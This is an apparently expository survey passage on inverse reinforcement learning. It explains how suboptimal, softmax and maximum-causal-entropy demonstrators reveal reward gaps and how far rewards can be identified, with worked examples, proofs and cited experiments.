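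*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies how to choose a policy for a new environment or new constraints. It sorts existing methods into three groups. "Best-case" methods pick any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. "Worst-case" methods look for the policy with the smallest loss under the least favourable feasible reward. They must restrict the rewards to a bounded region, because otherwise every policy's worst loss would be infinite, and the computation is generally hard. "On-average" methods minimise the average loss under a prior.

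Lazzati and Metelli show that a seemingly neutral prior, uniform over all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others. If state A in the running example had only one action, R would be optimal for about 61% of the rewards in this range, because the better of two random rewards at B tends to exceed a single random reward at A. Before seeing the demonstrator do anything, an observer with this prior would expect it to take R.

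Lazzati and Metelli therefore construct bounded regions of rewards in which every policy has the same volume of feasible rewards. They use the centroid, which is the average of all feasible rewards in the region. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over the feasible rewards equals its value under the centroid. Planning with the centroid thus gives the policy with the smallest average loss. They derive closed-form expressions for the centroid under all three demonstrator models and give an algorithm that estimates it from recorded demonstrations.

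This removes the bias between policies but cannot determine the size of a reward gap. In a single choice between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, the rewards that favour the first action form a triangle. At its centroid, the first action has reward 1/3 and the second −1/3, a gap of 2/3. With a range of −10 to 10, the same choice would give a gap of 6.7.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

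Some researchers keep the feasible set but replace the assumption that every demonstrator is optimal with a limit on how much reward a demonstrator loses. An imperfect demonstrator can then provide an upper bound on a gap, which an optimal one cannot. In the running example, suppose an observer has watched a maximally supportive demonstrator and then meets another that always takes L and loses at most 0.2 in total discounted reward. The gap at S, which could have been any positive number, must now be at most 0.2. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, show that adding imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one can shrink the feasible set significantly.

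In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that all demonstrators share the same true reward and that the observer knows an upper bound ε on each one's loss. They don't assume a softmax or any other model of how mistakes arise. To give ε a definite scale, they consider only non-negative rewards that sum to 1 over all states and actions.

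They prove that a demonstrator's loss equals the average of the gaps of its actions, weighted by how often it takes them:

Σ d(s,a) g(s,a) ≤ ε

Here d(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends on action a in state s, and ε limits each demonstrator's mistakes. With ε = 0, every action it takes must have a gap of zero, as with an optimal demonstrator. With a positive ε, the observer no longer knows which actions are optimal, because a demonstrator that always takes L might be making a small mistake or none.

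A reward remains feasible only if it keeps every demonstrator within budget. Adding a demonstrator therefore cannot enlarge the feasible set, and it shrinks the set exactly when some remaining reward would put the new demonstrator over budget. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. The set is guaranteed to shrink if ε is less than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends a fifth of its time on other pairs, the condition holds when ε is below 0.2/50 = 0.004. The threshold is so small partly because the rewards have to add up to 1.

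The data determine how close the set comes to that of an optimal demonstrator. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the largest loss that the truly optimal policy would have under any feasible reward, and they prove two bounds on it. The error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators spends its time almost as the optimal policy would and their average ε is small. It can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, if together they exclude all rewards under which the optimal policy does badly. This requires the relevant demonstrators to have losses close to their declared limits, because a loose limit excludes few rewards.

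Even at zero error, the constant reward remains feasible, because it gives every demonstrator a loss of zero, which is within any upper limit. A positive lower limit on the loss would exclude it, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a feasible set for a demonstrator whose loss lies in a known range. If that range is a single number, the constraint on the reward becomes an equation. In the running example, suppose an observer has watched the optimal demonstrator and also knows that another demonstrator loses exactly 0.18 by taking L. The observer then knows the gap at S, and the feasible set has four dimensions instead of five.

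Kim and colleagues deal with the constant reward through another selection rule, choosing the feasible reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy they assume is much worse. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals and compared it with an MCE model whose inverse temperature was 1 for every demonstrator. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps (lower is better).

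| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | MCE | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | MCE | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second pair of rows is more striking because no demonstrator there knows more than one portal. The MCE model fits one reward to all the recordings together, so the 19 demonstrators who walk past a portal outweigh the one who uses it. The feasible-set method does not weigh demonstrators against each other in this way. However, these results depend on the selection rule as well as on how much the set narrowed, and fitting the inverse temperature might have improved the MCE model's results.

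In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The learned model preferred the optimal answer to a nearly optimal one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-causal-entropy model and 50% for a constant reward.

All of this depends on the declared limits. The observer excludes the true reward if a limit is too low, and learns little from the demonstrator if it is too high. A recording of actions does not contain these limits. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking performance on validation data. They list the lack of a more principled method as a limitation of their work.

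## How the frequency of suboptimal actions reveals value gaps

Kim and colleagues must state limits on each demonstrator's loss because they assume nothing about how mistakes arise. An observer who knows how the frequency of a mistake depends on how much value it loses can measure the value gaps from the recorded behavior alone.

State B in the running example is the simplest case, because the episode ends after the action taken there. With β = 1, both noisy demonstrators take the better action with probability 0.769 and the worse one with probability 0.231. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3.3, and its natural logarithm is 1.2, which is the difference between the two rewards.

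The same calculation works for any softmax. Dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b))). Taking logarithms gives

Q(a) − Q(b) = (1/β) log( π(a) / π(b) )

The logarithm on the right is called the log-odds of a against b. When nothing follows the choice, Q is the expected reward, so dividing the log-odds by β gives the difference between the two actions' expected rewards. In longer problems it gives the difference between their Q-values, and the observer must then separate each action's reward from the value of what comes next.

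### Two lists of payoffs with the same best action

Suppose a demonstrator chooses once among three actions, and β = 1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, first list | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax frequencies | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Payoffs, second list | 2 | 1.9 | −10 |
| Softmax frequencies | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.000003 |

An optimal demonstrator takes action 1 every time under both lists, so an observer cannot tell the lists apart. A softmax demonstrator's action frequencies differ between the lists, and the observer can use them to calculate the value gaps. The first list's frequencies give gaps of log(0.665/0.245) ≈ 1 for action 2 and log(0.665/0.090) ≈ 2 for action 3. The second list's frequencies give gaps of 0.1 and 12, which show that action 2 is nearly as good as action 1 in the second problem and that action 3 is far worse.

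The optimal demonstrator's behaviour depends only on which payoff is largest, so it carries only ordinal information. The softmax frequencies also depend on the distances between payoffs, so they carry cardinal information. Similarly, in sport, the frequency of upsets shows how far apart teams are. If the better team won every match, the results would only rank them.

Adding 100 to all three payoffs would leave the frequencies unchanged, so the observer can't recover the payoffs' overall level. Recovering their scale requires knowing β, but the observer can work out the ratio between any two gaps without it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies MCE demonstrators and excludes deterministic ones from its framework because the entropy term is what makes the reward identifiable.

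The idea is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, trace it to Fechner's nineteenth-century work on sensation. They define a utility function as one for which a larger difference in utility between two options always goes with a higher frequency of choosing the better one. So if someone picks a over c exactly as often as c over b, then c lies halfway between a and b in utility.

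Davidson and Marschak also explain why the method needs mistakes. Suppose someone always prefers six cents to five and always prefers $5,000 to nothing. Both frequencies are 1, so the definition would make an extra cent worth as much as $5,000. Davidson and Marschak cite an old adage from psychophysics that differences people notice equally often are equal "unless noticed always or never". This exception applies to an optimal demonstrator, who always chooses the better option.

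### Noisy comparisons say more than perfect ones

Skalse and colleagues prove a parallel result for data in which a person compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. In the noisy version, the person chooses by a softmax over the total discounted reward of each stretch. An observer who knows β and the exact choice frequencies for every possible pair can determine the reward of every transition that can happen, without even the ambiguity of potential shaping (Theorem 3.8).

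The result is this strong because some pairs compare a single step with an empty stretch, which has a total reward of 0. In the running example with β = 1, the person prefers a step at A, with reward 1, to the empty stretch with probability 0.731. The log-odds are 1, which is the reward itself and not just a difference between rewards.

A person who never errs reveals only the order of the stretches. Doubling all rewards never changes that order, and in some environments no other increasing change that keeps zero at zero does either (Theorem 3.10). In the running example, every comparison would have the same result if the better action at B had any reward above 1.11 instead of 1.2. With noise, the person prefers the better step at B to a step at A with probability 0.550, so the observer learns that the difference in reward is 0.2.

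A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who sometimes makes mistakes, is therefore strictly more informative than an optimal one. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on unlimited data and on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal cardinal information.

### Other kinds of noise

Random mistakes can't be used to measure value gaps if their frequency doesn't depend on how much value they lose. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the best action, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* describes this as a model of either slips of the hand or deliberate exploration. With ε = 0.1 and a uniform pick among all three actions, the frequencies are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033 under both lists of payoffs. The agent takes the action with payoff −10 as often as the one with payoff 1.9, so an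 observer learns only which action is best.

A probit agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. It adds normally distributed noise to the difference between two actions' values and picks whichever action then looks better. If an agent picks the better action 73.1% of the time, an observer who assumes a probit model with a noise variance of 1 will infer a value gap of 0.616, whereas one who assumes a softmax (logit) model with β = 1 will infer a gap of 1.

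Part of this disagreement is only a difference in units, because logit noise with β = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.81. The last column of the table removes that part by rescaling the probit gaps so that the two models agree at 0.731.

| Frequency of the better action | Logit gap | Probit gap | Probit gap, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.616 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.08 |
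| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 | 3.78 |
| 0.999994 | 12.0 | 4.37 | 7.10 |

The two models give nearly the same value gap for common mistakes, but for a mistake that happens once in about 160,000 choices, the gap is 12 under one model and about 7 under the other. The form of the noise therefore matters most for the worst actions, which an observer will also see least often.

The same problem occurs in estimation. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) reports a simulation that fitted a logistic model to paired comparisons with normal noise of variance 1. The estimated strength of one item had a bias of more than 0.16, while a method that assumed no particular noise shape had almost none. Logistic noise with a variance of 1 produced a similar bias, so the scale of the noise probably explains much of it. When the noise exactly matched the logistic model's assumptions,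 that model was usually the less biased of the two.

An observer does not always need a full formula for the noise to infer value gaps. Davidson and Marschak's definition requires only that frequencies rise with differences in utility, in the same way for every pair of options. They show that if the set of options is also rich enough, for instance if any two options have a midpoint between them, the frequencies determine the utilities except for their zero point and unit. Three payoffs are far too few for this. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, also leaves the relation between reward gaps and frequencies unspecified, but learns a policy directly from the preferences instead of estimating the reward.

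*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that, without an assumption about the noise, choice frequencies don't reveal even which option is better. Suppose that x seems better than y by 1 on 70% of occasions and worse by 3 on the other 30%. The person picks x 70% of the time, although x is worth 0.2 less than y on average. Ruling this out requires an assumption such as symmetric noise, which the logit and probit models make.

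They propose using response times instead. People decide faster when the difference between options is larger, so in this example the rare choices of y would be unusually quick. If choices of y are not much faster than choices of x, the observer can conclude that x is better without knowing the shape of the noise. To use this method, inverse reinforcement learning would need demonstrations recorded with reliable decision times.

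### Simulated demonstrators with biases

Other departures from optimality besides noise can also help an observer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared a rational demonstrator with eight irrational ones, each built by changing one part of the Bellman equation. One chose noisily, some were short-sighted or overly optimistic, and another planned as if it could control random events. Their noisy demonstrator averages over its own future noise when it plans, so in longer problems it differs from both noisy models compared here.

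The proof covers the simplest case, a choice between two actions. One has a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 up to some limit, and the other has a reward of 0. A rational demonstrator always takes the first action, so its behaviour carries no information about θ. A softmax demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)). This probability is different for every θ, so an observer who knows it exactly can identify θ, however many candidates there are.

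The experiments used short recordings instead of exact probabilities. Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each, and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated recordings of 3, 15 and 30 steps and computed the exact posterior distribution over the rewards for an observer who knew the demonstrator's type. They measured log loss, which is low when the posterior gives the true reward a high probability.

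With enough data, every type of irrationality had at least one setting that beat the rational demonstrator, except a bias in how the demonstrator perceives gains and losses. At 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist, followed by one that misjudged how random its environment was and then by the noisy demonstrator with β = 10. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones. The statistical test compared the best setting of each type with the rational demonstrator, so it shows only that irrationality can help.

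In a driving simulation, a car has to merge into a lane with two other cars, and the observer must work out which of four possible weights the driver puts on keeping to a target speed. A driver with a longer planning horizon is closer to rational.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

An observer who gives each weight a probability of one quarter starts with a log loss of log 4 = 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon teaches the observer almost nothing, because it merges between the two cars whatever the weight is. With the shorter horizons, a driver who cares enough about speed overtakes the front car by going off the road. The information gained is close to that from splitting the four weights into two pairs (0.693) or into one and three (0.562). The short-sighted driver makes no random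 mistakes and is informative because its best plan changes with the reward, but its demonstration includes driving off the road.

These gains depend on knowing the demonstrator's type. When the observer treated every irrational demonstrator as noisily rational with β = 10, inference became so poor that the observer could do better by ignoring the recording and keeping its prior. In a grid world, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond its horizon, and the observer concluded that the distant reward could not be much larger. The harm from assuming the wrong type greatly exceeded the differences between the types. In many cases, the observer still did better than with the noisily rational model when it assumed the right type with the wrong parameter or confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

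Some of that damage may come from the high fixed value of β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) find in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, action 2 has a probability of 0.245 if β = 1 but 0.000045 if β = 10. An observer who assumes β = 10 will therefore treat one ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true payoffs.

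Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by asking demonstrators to act on a reward that the observer already knew. The fitted softmax led to better rewards than a default of β = 1 for simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment, but it made no difference for optimists. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, for which the controls were deliberately awkward, but not with comparisons, where people made few mistakes.

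### Whether people choose by a softmax

A single set of choice frequencies cannot test the softmax model. If every action has a positive frequency, the log-odds always produce payoffs that fit perfectly, even if the person was choosing in some other way. A test has to compare the frequencies with an independent measure of value or change the available options.

In a 1951 study described by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Mosteller and Nogee estimated the utility of money from bets that people accepted about half the time. For the remaining bets, people chose the better option more often when the difference in utility was larger. This is evidence against a constant error rate like the epsilon-greedy agent's, but it is consistent with both the probit and logit models.

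Changing the available options tests a distinctive property of the softmax, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this property as an axiom in 1959. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) restates his theorem that, if all probabilities are positive, the axiom makes each option's probability proportional to a fixed number for that option. Writing that number as an exponential gives the softmax.

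People violate the axiom in experiments. As *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* recounts, Amos Tversky showed in the 1970s that adding an option similar to an existing one can change the odds between the original options. Later, Huber, Payne and Puto found that adding a decoy, an option similar to an existing one but clearly worse, can raise the share of people who choose the better of the two. A softmax with fixed payoffs cannot produce this effect, because a new option can only take probability away from the existing ones.

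*Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports an experiment with risky bets in which participants chose such decoys in only about 2% of trials, yet the decoys influenced their choices between the other options. Suppose a decoy shifts choices between two equally good options from 50:50 to 60:40. An observer who assumes a softmax with β = 1 will infer a value gap of log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 between them, although neither payoff has changed.

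Near-duplicate options cause a related error. A person who is indifferent between two routes might take each half the time. If a trivial variant of the second route becomes available, they might still take the first route half the time and split the rest evenly between the other two. The frequencies are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the log-odds wrongly imply that the first route is worth log 2 = 0.69 more than either of the others. *LESS is More* (2020) addresses this problem for robots that learn from human movements, where almost every path has countless near-copies. It builds on extensions of Luce's model that group similar options together.

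The size of these distortions in ordinary behaviour is less clear. Researchers often design the options to produce context effects, and *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) identifies pitfalls in a common way of measuring them. The evidence that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer is much stronger than the evidence for the exponential formula, so the order of the inferred gaps is more reliable than their exact sizes.

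## Recovering rewards from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

In a problem with several steps, the log-odds of two actions reflect both the rewards of the actions and the values of the states they lead to. An observer who knows that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational can turn the log-odds into rewards by choosing one number per state. The calculation goes as follows:

1. In each state, find the action that the demonstrator takes most often. All actions in a state share the same denominator in the softmax, and the exponential is an increasing function, so this action has the highest Q*. It is therefore optimal, with an advantage of 0.
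2. Compare every action with the most frequent one to get its advantage:

A*(s,a) = (1/β) [ log π(a|s) − log max_a′ π(a′|s) ]

3. Choose any number V(s) for each state, with V = 0 at terminal states, and compute the expected rewards:

r(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The formula for the advantage applies the log-odds rule separately in each state. It requires β but not the discount factor or the transition probabilities, which matter only once the observer chooses V.

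The formula for the reward has the same form as the one for an optimal demonstrator's feasible set, with A* in place of −g. The action frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator determine the penalty for each action, so the observer can choose only V. With an optimal demonstrator, the observer could also choose the size of the penalty g for every action the demonstrator avoids.

Every choice of V gives a reward r that explains the behaviour. As with an optimal demonstrator, V is the optimal value function of r, so A* is the advantage function of r. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with reward r would therefore choose each action with the same probability as the observed one.

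### Three rewards for the same behaviour

In the running example with β = 1, the demonstrator takes L with probability 0.455 and R with probability 0.545. L has an advantage of log(0.455/0.545) = −0.18, and R has an advantage of 0. Both actions at A have an advantage of 0. At B, the better action has an advantage of 0 and the worse one has an advantage of −1.2.

The table shows the rewards that follow from three choices of V, written in the order S, A, B.

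| | V = (1.08, 1, 1.2) | V = (0, 0, 0) | V = (0, −5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L at S | 0 | −0.18 | 4.32 |
| R at S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either action at A | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Better action at B | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse action at B | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The first choice returns the true reward because it uses the true optimal values. With V = 0, the reward of each action is its advantage. A demonstrator with these rewards would not need to look ahead, since the best action in every state has reward 0 and every mistake brings an immediate negative reward. The observer therefore can't tell a demonstrator who goes right to get the 1.2 at B from one who mildly dislikes going left.

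In the last column, L has a much higher reward than R, but the demonstrator still prefers R because both actions at A have a reward of −5. The behaviour does not even show which of the two actions at S has the higher immediate reward.

With three free state values, the feasible set has three dimensions out of six. An optimal demonstrator leaves five dimensions open, because the gaps at S and B are also free. The difference grows with the number of actions. In a problem with ten non-terminal states, five actions in each and no ties, an optimal demonstrator leaves all 50 dimensions open and a Boltzmann-rational one leaves ten. If β were unknown, the Boltzmann-rational case would have one more dimension, because the scale of the gaps would also be free.

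The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, unlike an optimal one, also visits A, so the observer can learn its policy there from recordings that start at S.

### Why only shaping and redistribution remain

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither transformation changes the advantages, so the policy stays the same.

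It remains to show that no other change has this property. Suppose that two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy. The inversion computes the advantages from the policy and β alone, so both rewards have the same advantage function A*. Their optimal value functions V₁* and V₂* may differ. Take the difference as a potential:

Φ(s) = V₁*(s) − V₂*(s)

This is a valid potential because both values are 0 at terminal states. Shaping R₁ with Φ lowers its Q-function by Φ, which gives

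Q₁* − Φ = (A* + V₁*) − (V₁* − V₂*) = A* + V₂* = Q₂*

The shaped version of R₁ has the same optimal Q-function as R₂. A Q-function determines the expected reward of every state and action, so the two rewards can differ only by S′-redistribution. Shaping followed by S′-redistribution therefore transforms R₁ into R₂, which completes the proof. In the table, shaping with the potential Φ = (1.08, 1, 1.2) transforms the first column into the second.

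Skalse and colleagues reach the theorem through a more general result (Lemmas C.1 and C.2). They consider a demonstrator who applies a softmax to the advantages of some base policy π₀, as though it would follow π₀ after the current action. Advantages average to zero under their own policy, so an observer who knows π₀ can compute them:

A_π₀(s,a) = (1/β) [ log π(a|s) − Σ_a′ π₀(a′|s) log π(a′|s) ]

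If π₀ is optimal, it takes only the most frequent actions, and the sum becomes the logarithm of the largest probability, as in the formula above.

For other base policies, the observer must learn π₀ from another source. Suppose the demonstrator at S evaluates each action as though it would choose at random afterwards. L then has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 and R has value 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With β = 1, the demonstrator therefore takes L 59% of the time, and an observer who assumed the most frequent action was optimal would infer L when the optimal action is R.

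A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals its base policy, because its most frequent actions are exactly the optimal ones. All optimal policies have the same Q-function, and the softmax gives tied actions equal probabilities, so ties cause no difficulty and the observer doesn't need to assume maximal support.

### Every policy that uses all actions fits some reward

The inversion requires only that the policy take every action with positive probability, and the reward it returns always reproduces that policy. Every such policy is therefore Boltzmann-rational for some reward (the model is surjective onto these policies). Skalse and Abate give the same argument in terms of Q-functions. The action probabilities are always the softmax of some Q-function, and every Q-function belongs to some reward.

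As with single choices, no recording from a single environment can therefore refute the model if the observer allows all rewards, however long the episodes are. Suppose that, purely out of habit, someone at B takes the worse action nine times out of ten. Inverting the model with β = 1 fits this behavior perfectly but wrongly gives that action a reward log 9 ≈ 2.2 higher than the other's.

Restricting the rewards makes the model testable. If rewards could depend only on the state, both actions at B would be equally good, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take each half the time. If the demonstrator instead took one of them with frequency 0.769, either the model or the restriction would be wrong.

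The Boltzmann-rational model excludes any policy that never takes some action, because that action's log-probability would be minus infinity, which no finite reward can produce. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such an action as possible but rare.

### Bayesian inference from short recordings

A real recording gives the observer only estimates of the action probabilities. After 100 visits to S, the estimated gap between L and R has a standard error of about 0.20, which is larger than the gap itself. There is a 16% chance that L is the more frequent action in the recording, in which case the observer would conclude from the inversion that L is optimal. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 10,000 visits. If an action is missing from the recording, its estimated gap is infinite.

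Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, avoids inverting the raw frequencies. It asks how probable the recording D would be under each candidate reward, and multiplies the probabilities of the recorded actions:

P(D|R) = Π exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s,a′))

The posterior probability of R is proportional to this likelihood times the prior. The transition probabilities affect how likely the recorded states are, but these factors are the same for every reward, so they cancel (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

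Suppose an observer of the running example compares the true reward with a rival that gives both actions at A a reward of 2. The demonstrator would take R at S with probability 0.545 under the true reward and 0.327 under the rival. If it takes R in seven of ten visits to S, the recording is about 11 times as probable under the true reward, so the odds in favour of the true reward rise by that factor. If it had taken L in seven of the ten visits, the recording would have been evidence for the rival.

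As with an optimal demonstrator, no amount of data changes the relative probabilities of rewards in the same ambiguity class. Suppose the six rewards have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even after unlimited data, the posterior means would be 0.13 for L, −0.13 for R, 0.06 for each action at A, and 0.54 and −0.66 for the two actions at B. These rewards have the right gaps, but the prior determines the state values, giving more weight to those that keep the rewards small. The reward at A, whose true value is 1, still has a posterior standard deviation of 0.65.

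### From Q-values to rewards

Evaluating the likelihood for a given reward takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to solve the whole decision problem to find Q*. Ramachandran and Amir explored the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through candidate rewards, and had to solve the problem again many times.

Several later methods instead treat the Q-values as the unknowns, evaluate the likelihood directly, and rearrange the Bellman equation to get the expected rewards in one step. ValueWalk, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applies this to the random walk and scales better than Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm.

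Bajgar and colleagues replace the random walk with a neural network that outputs a normal distribution over Q-values. The network also has to represent correlations between Q-values. Adding a constant to all Q-values in a state doesn't change the likelihood, so the observer may know the difference between two Q-values precisely while knowing little about either one. This is the potential-shaping ambiguity expressed in Q-values.

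They tested the method, QVIRL, on 100 random grid worlds with 64 squares each. The observer saw five demonstrations of five steps each, from a demonstrator with β = 2. They compared QVIRL with ValueWalk and with AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), which keeps only a single estimate of the Q-function. The last column of the table gives the return of the policy that is best under the posterior mean reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the truly optimal policy scores 100.

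| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's intervals are much too narrow, because a single Q-function implies a single reward, which leaves out most of the uncertainty. The intervals of the other two methods contain the truth about as often as they should, though they can still be wide. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, a first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and scored close to a leading method that gives no measure of uncertainty (19.7 against 20.0 in Pong, 701 against 740 in Space Invaders). The demonstrators in both the grid worlds and the Atari games were Boltzmann-rational by design, so these results provide little evidence about how well the likelihood describes human behavior.

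People can depart from the Boltzmann-rational model by trying to be understood. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) starts with an observer who uses the likelihood above and a uniform prior over a finite list of rewards. It then models a teacher who anticipates this observer and favours paths that give the true reward a high posterior probability.

In one experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or deducted points. Half of the people simply did the task, and the others knew that a partner would learn from watching them. Those teaching took detours across safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing the task.

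A demonstrator who only makes random mistakes would rarely produce such loops. To check whether extra randomness could explain them, Ho and colleagues fitted the temperature of the Boltzmann model to the teachers' behaviour, but their teaching model still fitted better. Despite the detours, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that did not model teaching recovered the tile rewards more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it.

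## Recovering rewards from a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator

A maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator's most frequent action is not always optimal. In the running example, the demonstrator takes L more often than R, although R has the higher Q*. The inversion therefore starts from the soft value of a state, which includes a bonus for randomness, rather than from the assumption that the most frequent action in each state is optimal.

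### From the entropy bonus to a softmax

The MCE demonstrator maximises its expected discounted rewards plus 1/β times the entropy of its policy in each state it visits. Consider one state, and suppose we already know Q_soft(s,a), the value of taking a now and doing as well as possible under this objective afterwards. The demonstrator then chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a) Q_soft(s,a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log p(a)

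At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the objective unchanged to first order. The derivative with respect to p(a), Q_soft(s,a) − (1/β)(log p(a) + 1), must therefore be the same for every action. So log p(a) equals βQ_soft(s,a) plus a constant that is the same for all actions in the state, and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives the softmax. Entropy is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. Substituting the softmax into the objective gives the soft value, V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s,a)).

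At B with β = 1, the demonstrator earns an average reward of 0.922 and an entropy bonus of 0.541, for a soft value of 1.463. Always taking the better action would earn 1.2 and no bonus. At A, both actions give a reward of 1, so the demonstrator chooses each with probability 1/2 and gets the maximum bonus for two actions, log 2 = 0.693. The soft value of A is therefore 1.693, and the same calculation at S gives 2.119.

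### One reward for every choice of soft values

Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives (1/β) log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s). Since Q_soft(s,a) is the expected reward r(s,a) plus γE[V_soft(s′)], we can solve for the reward:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here V is the soft value function. With V = (2.119, 1.693, 1.463) for S, A and B, the formula recovers the true rewards from the demonstrator's policy.

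| | log π(a\|s) | V(s) | γE[V(s′)] | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L at S | −0.595 | 2.119 | 1.524 | 0 |
| R at S | −0.802 | 2.119 | 1.317 | 0 |
| Either action at A | −0.693 | 1.693 | 0 | 1 |
| Better action at B | −0.263 | 1.463 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Worse action at B | −1.463 | 1.463 | 0 | 0 |

The observer knows only the first column of numbers. The other two depend on V, which the recording does not contain.

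In their Theorem 1, Cao and colleagues assume that the discount factor is below 1 and that the observed policy gives every action a positive probability. They prove that, for any function V that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward has V as its soft value function and the observed policy as its soft-optimal policy. The formula above gives that reward.

Half of the proof is a substitution, since the formula gives r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s). The log-sum-exp of the right-hand side over the actions is V(s), because the probabilities sum to 1, so V solves the soft Bellman equation for r.

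It remains to exclude a second solution W, which would lead to a different policy. Let g(s) = β(W(s) − V(s)). Writing out the soft Bellman equation for W gives

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s′)])

By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. So in the state where g is smallest, g_min is at least γ times an average of g over the next states, and therefore at least γ g_min. Since γ is below 1, g_min can't be negative. If g_min were −1 and γ were 0.9, −1 would have to be at least −0.9, which is false. A similar argument in the state where g is largest gives g_max ≤ γ g_max, so g_max can't be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere, and W equals V.

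Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, rules out a second solution in a different way. Applying the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation to two candidate Q-functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. This step leaves solutions unchanged, so two solutions can't differ.

The formula also covers every reward that explains the policy, because each such reward has its own soft value function and we can rearrange its soft Bellman equation in the same way. Two rewards in the feasible set therefore differ by U(s) − γE[U(s′)], where U is the difference between their soft values. This is potential shaping with Φ = −U. If rewards may depend on the next state, they are also ambiguous up to S′-redistribution, so the overall ambiguity is the same as for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

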